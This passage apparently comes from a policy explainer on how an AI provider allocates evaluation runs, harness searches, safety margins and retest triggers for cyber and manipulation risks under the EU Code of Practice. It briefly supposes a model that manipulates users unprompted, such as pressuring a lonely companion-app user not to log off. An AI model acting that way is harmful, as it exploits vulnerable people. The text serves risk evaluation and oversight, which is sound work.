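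28 + 4 + 5 + 12 = 49%

No run in the array combines all three options, so the provider uses the first of the 12 strengthening runs to test this prediction. That run scores 46%, which suggests that the gains overlap a little. Engineers then read the logs of failed attempts and try eight changes, including swapping in a specialist firm's harness. The best version scores 51%, and doubling its budget to 128 million tokens raises that to 55%. The provider freezes this setup and runs it twice on the held-out tasks, where it scores 53% and 51%. A small drop from 55% is expected because the provider picked the highest of several noisy scores.

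The provider uses the last eight runs to test customer configurations. It draws them at random, in proportion to use, from the group of unattended agents with security or network tools. It rebuilds each one and runs it on the held-out tasks. The highest score is 47%.

| Part | Runs | The provider may claim | It may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 4 | The model can solve at least about 44% of such tasks, and it is better than its predecessor | That the product's filters would stop a determined attacker |
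| Pairwise screening | 16 | Budget, context handling and tools matter most, on average | That no untested combination does much better |
| Strengthening | 12 | A competent team can get about 52% with 128 million tokens an attempt | That 52% is the ceiling, since the score was still rising |
| Customer sample | 8 | None of eight configurations drawn from the riskiest group beat the provider's own best | That dangerous configurations are rare |

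With only eight clean runs, up to about 31% of the use in that group could still be dangerous at 95% confidence, and the runs provide no evidence about other customers. They may also reasonably seem unnecessary, since a strongest setup that stays below the threshold is supposed to cover every weaker one.

The eight runs are useful because the search can fail, and the people who ran it are badly placed to notice, since they share habits and blind spots that their customers don't. If one of the eight had scored 60%, the provider would have learned that the search had missed a stronger setup, and should have moved runs back into the search. Eighty runs would be too many for this check.

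Computing for the whole plan would cost just under $40,000 if costs scale with the token limit from AISI's average of about $10 for 50 million tokens and the product and customer runs also cost $10 an attempt. The engineers who read logs and rebuild customers' tools will probably cost more.

### The same forty runs for manipulation

Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. When a political operator directs a model to manipulate people, the danger resembles hacking, and roughly the same budget split would work. The harder case is a propensity to manipulate without being told to, as when the model in a companion app pressures a lonely user not to log off.

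This harm adds up over ordinary use, so most of the runs should test ordinary use. A reasonable split would be 20 runs on sampled customer configurations, 8 in the provider's own chat product, 8 for screening and 4 for deliberate provocation. Screening can be smaller because most of the relevant factors are yes-or-no questions: whether the app remembers earlier conversations, whether it has a persona, whether the deployer set a sales target. Eight runs can cover every pair of options for up to seven such factors. In the provocation runs, testers write instructions that a greedy deployer might write and see how far the model goes. These runs replace the search for the strongest setup, which has no clear meaning here.

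Each run also needs many more conversations. If the model manipulates someone in 1 conversation out of 1,000, a run of 100 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000. Conversations cost far less than hacking attempts, so this is affordable.

Even if 20 tested configurations all come back clean, up to about 14% of use could still be in configurations that behave badly. The provider can report a rate for each configuration and a rough weighted average with its uncertainty, but it can't claim to have found the worst case.

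### When one more integration is worth testing

A provider could always test one more integration. European law uses the principle of proportionality to decide when a requirement goes too far, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply it to tests of AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*. Several of them work at the AI Office or the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the article doesn't represent the AI Office's views or commit it to anything, according to the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

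The principle of proportionality requires the AI Office's demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues mostly discuss the choice between kinds of test, but they list scaffolding as one factor that changes how much a test costs and reveals, so their reasoning also applies to integrations.

A *suitable* test provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues ask whether the test is realistic, sensitive to real changes in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous. A hacking assessment of a support bot that can't run commands would fail on sensitivity, because the bot would score close to zero with both last year's model and next year's.

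A test is *necessary* if no other test reveals as much for less burden. Burden includes both money and intrusion into a company's business. Suppose a hospital's agent and a public harness have the same network scanner and similar permissions. Testing the public harness would probably reveal as much about hacking without touching the hospital's data. This criterion also rules out the many near-duplicates among the 221,184 configurations on the imagined menu.

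*Balancing* means weighing what a test reveals against its burden, taking into account the model's risk profile and the provider's size. Mougan and colleagues add that it matters how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted". For example, a company that left five days for testing before a launch date it chose itself would have a weak case for skipping an integration.

They offer no formula for balancing and call it a normative judgment. A rough calculation can still discipline it. If another integration costs $10,000 to rebuild and test, and there is a 2% chance that the result would change the decision to release, the test is worth its price when a wrong decision would cost more than

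$10,000 / 0.02 = $500,000

That is a low threshold for a model that might help someone hack hospitals. If a model fails simple hacking puzzles in several good harnesses, the chance might be 1 in 10,000, and the threshold rises to $100 million.

Mougan and colleagues recommend a tiered process: a provider starts with cheap tests and moves to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. They illustrate it with three test suites for finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, the model sees the code that contains a planted flaw, which makes the task unrealistically easy, so only a failure is informative. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to be the most expensive. Each suite can be necessary, because each provides a level of information that the others can't provide more cheaply.

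The case study gives no cost figures, so it illustrates the method without showing that anyone can apply it. The tiers also have a weakness when applied to integrations. Failing a cheap test clears a model only if the model caused the failure, and some harnesses fail for reasons unrelated to the model, as PI did when a command hung. Mougan and colleagues want the failure to be convincing and unambiguous, which in practice should mean that the model fails in at least two unrelated harnesses.

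They also give considerable weight to the *precautionary principle*, so a provider keeps testing until it has adequate confidence in its risk estimate. This conflicts with proportionality, and balancing the two remains a matter of judgment.

### A margin for the integrations nobody tested

Some integrations will still be untested when testing ends. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice account for them under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. These companies sort each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must leave a *safety margin* when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to take into account possible under-elicitation, how accurate similar assessments were in the past, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the possibility that people get around safeguards. The measure requires an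 "appropriate" margin but doesn't set a number.

In the cyber example, the best held-out score is 52% and the threshold is 65%, which leaves 13 points. Doubling the budget added 4 points, and the provider thinks that a serious gang could spend four times as much on one target as it did. Two more doublings would bring the score to about 60%. Suppose also that within six months of the previous release, an outside firm beat the provider's own best score for that model by 9 points. If the same happens again on top of the larger budget, the total is

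52 + 8 + 9 = 69%

which is over the threshold. But the outside firm may have done better last time mainly because it spent more. In that case the 8 and the 9 measure partly the same thing, and the estimate could be as low as 61%. So whether the model counts as safe depends on why the provider was wrong about the previous one, which it can find out by rerunning the firm's harness at its own old budget. It can also spend a few more runs at 512 million tokens and replace the extrapolated 8 points with measured ones.

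If the margin still looks too small, Measure 4.2 commits the provider, before proceeding, to add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then to assess the risk again.

The Model Report that signatories send to the AI Office must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which the argument for release would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). It must also include the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will integrate the model into their systems (Measure 7.3).

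A provider could meet the duty in Measure 7.2 with a condition such as "if capabilities increase significantly", but that is too vague for anyone to hold the provider to it. A useful condition includes a number, such as "if any setup that costs under $500 an attempt solves more than 60% of the held-out tasks". Anyone with access to the tasks could show that this condition had been met.

### Retest triggers

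Measure 7.6 requires an update of the report when something materially undermines the argument for release. Its examples include access to additional tools, more computing at the time of use, changed integrations, serious incidents, and better methods of testing. Four events would translate these into a routine for the cyber example:

| Trigger | When to act | What to run first |
|---|---|---|
| A new harness feature, such as better memory | a widely used harness adopts it | the frozen best setup with the feature added, twice |
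| A new class of tools, such as control of industrial equipment | customers or public repositories start to offer it | a few runs with the tool, then a new factor in the array |
| A shift in use | the riskiest group grows from 2% to 4% of use | no runs at first: reweight the old results, then sample the group again |
| An outside result above the provider's own | anyone beats 52% on comparable tasks | the outsider's harness on the held-out tasks |

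The levels are judgment calls, but a provider should set them before release, when it doesn't yet know which answer would be convenient. The first runs can be light. Measure 1.2 already calls for signatories to run lighter tests at set points in a model's life and to test more thoroughly if the results warrant it. These lighter tests need not meet the standards for full evaluations.

The provider should respond fastest to the last trigger, because a better outside score on comparable tasks shows that the assessment was too low. The other three only suggest that it might be out of date. The provider shouldn't wait for a perfect comparison. If the outsider used different tasks, the provider can check whether the assessment was too low by running the outsider's harness on the held-out set, which takes about one run.

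The deadline for a new assessment depends on who made the change. A provider that deliberately changes its model has to finish the assessment before the change reaches the market. For anything else, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. If an open-source project releases a harness that makes the model much better at hacking, that period starts only when the provider learns of it. The deadline is less clear when a provider improves its own product's harness without changing the model. Extra tools count as grounds for an update, but a new compaction method in a coding agent is arguably not a change to the model. The cautious reading is that the provider should test before releasing the harness, because it controls the release date.

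Providers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one that has passed assessment.

Providers learn of some triggers only if customers tell them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office now has a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A deployer that discovers an alarming new use could therefore report it to the regulator before the provider notices.

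### Who decides what is enough

The provider makes the first decision. It writes the risk scenarios, defines the tiers and picks the margin, and it must submit the Model Report by the time of release but doesn't have to wait for approval. A reasonable argument for this is that nobody else has the unreleased model or knows as much about it, and the recitals of the European Commission's chapter allow for unconventional methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The argument against it is that the company with the most to gain from a release also judges whether it tested enough.

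The AI Office can later overrule a provider's decision about how many integrations to test. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a guide to that part of the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may demand access to the model through its API or to its source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine. Mougan and colleagues point out that EU courts give regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments, so a provider that disagreed about the number of integrations might find it hard to win in court.

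The AI Office has committed to little so far. On AI agents, the European Commission points providers to the rule in Appendix 3.2 on matching expected use, but calls its thinking preliminary. Staffing also limits the Office. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask for the capacity to verify evaluation results.

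Outside experts also have a claim to a say, because signatories to the Code promise evaluations that are at least *state of the art*, which the Code defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of a memo the policy organisation wrote with a group at Oxford, argues that the wider community of experts determines where that forefront lies, whether or not providers have accepted it. On this view, anyone can advance the forefront with claims that hold up, for instance through independent reproduction. A new method would have to be feasible for providers to adopt, impose a burden proportionate to its effect, and be verifiable by outsiders.

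Suppose a university group publishes a harness that raises hacking scores by 15 points, and two other groups reproduce the result. If the state of the art is whatever leading providers do, a provider can ignore the harness until its competitors adopt it, but on The Future Society's reading, the provider's search is out of date as soon as the result is established.

That reading fits the wording better, because it would be strange if only companies could advance the forefront of research. Its weakness is that harnesses change every few weeks while peer review and reproduction take months, so somebody has to announce when a method has become obligatory. The Future Society gives this job to the AI Office, supported by the Scientific Panel of independent experts who advise on the AI Act, and proposes a register of current methods. The Office would still decide, but on evidence that companies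 don't control. The panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Independent testers could also settle disputes about an integration by running it themselves. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office proposed scoring such testers on their qualifications and their independence from providers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that the feedback was positive, with some concerns, and that the Office's views may still change.

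The AI Office's first use of its new enforcement powers gives little sign that the choice of test setups is a priority. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, the requests covered protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and the monitoring of models in use. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Neither account mentions elicitation or harnesses. The requests may have gone further, though. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about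 Article 55 of the AI Act, which contains the duty to evaluate models.

In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about their recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many there had been, how they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments as a result.
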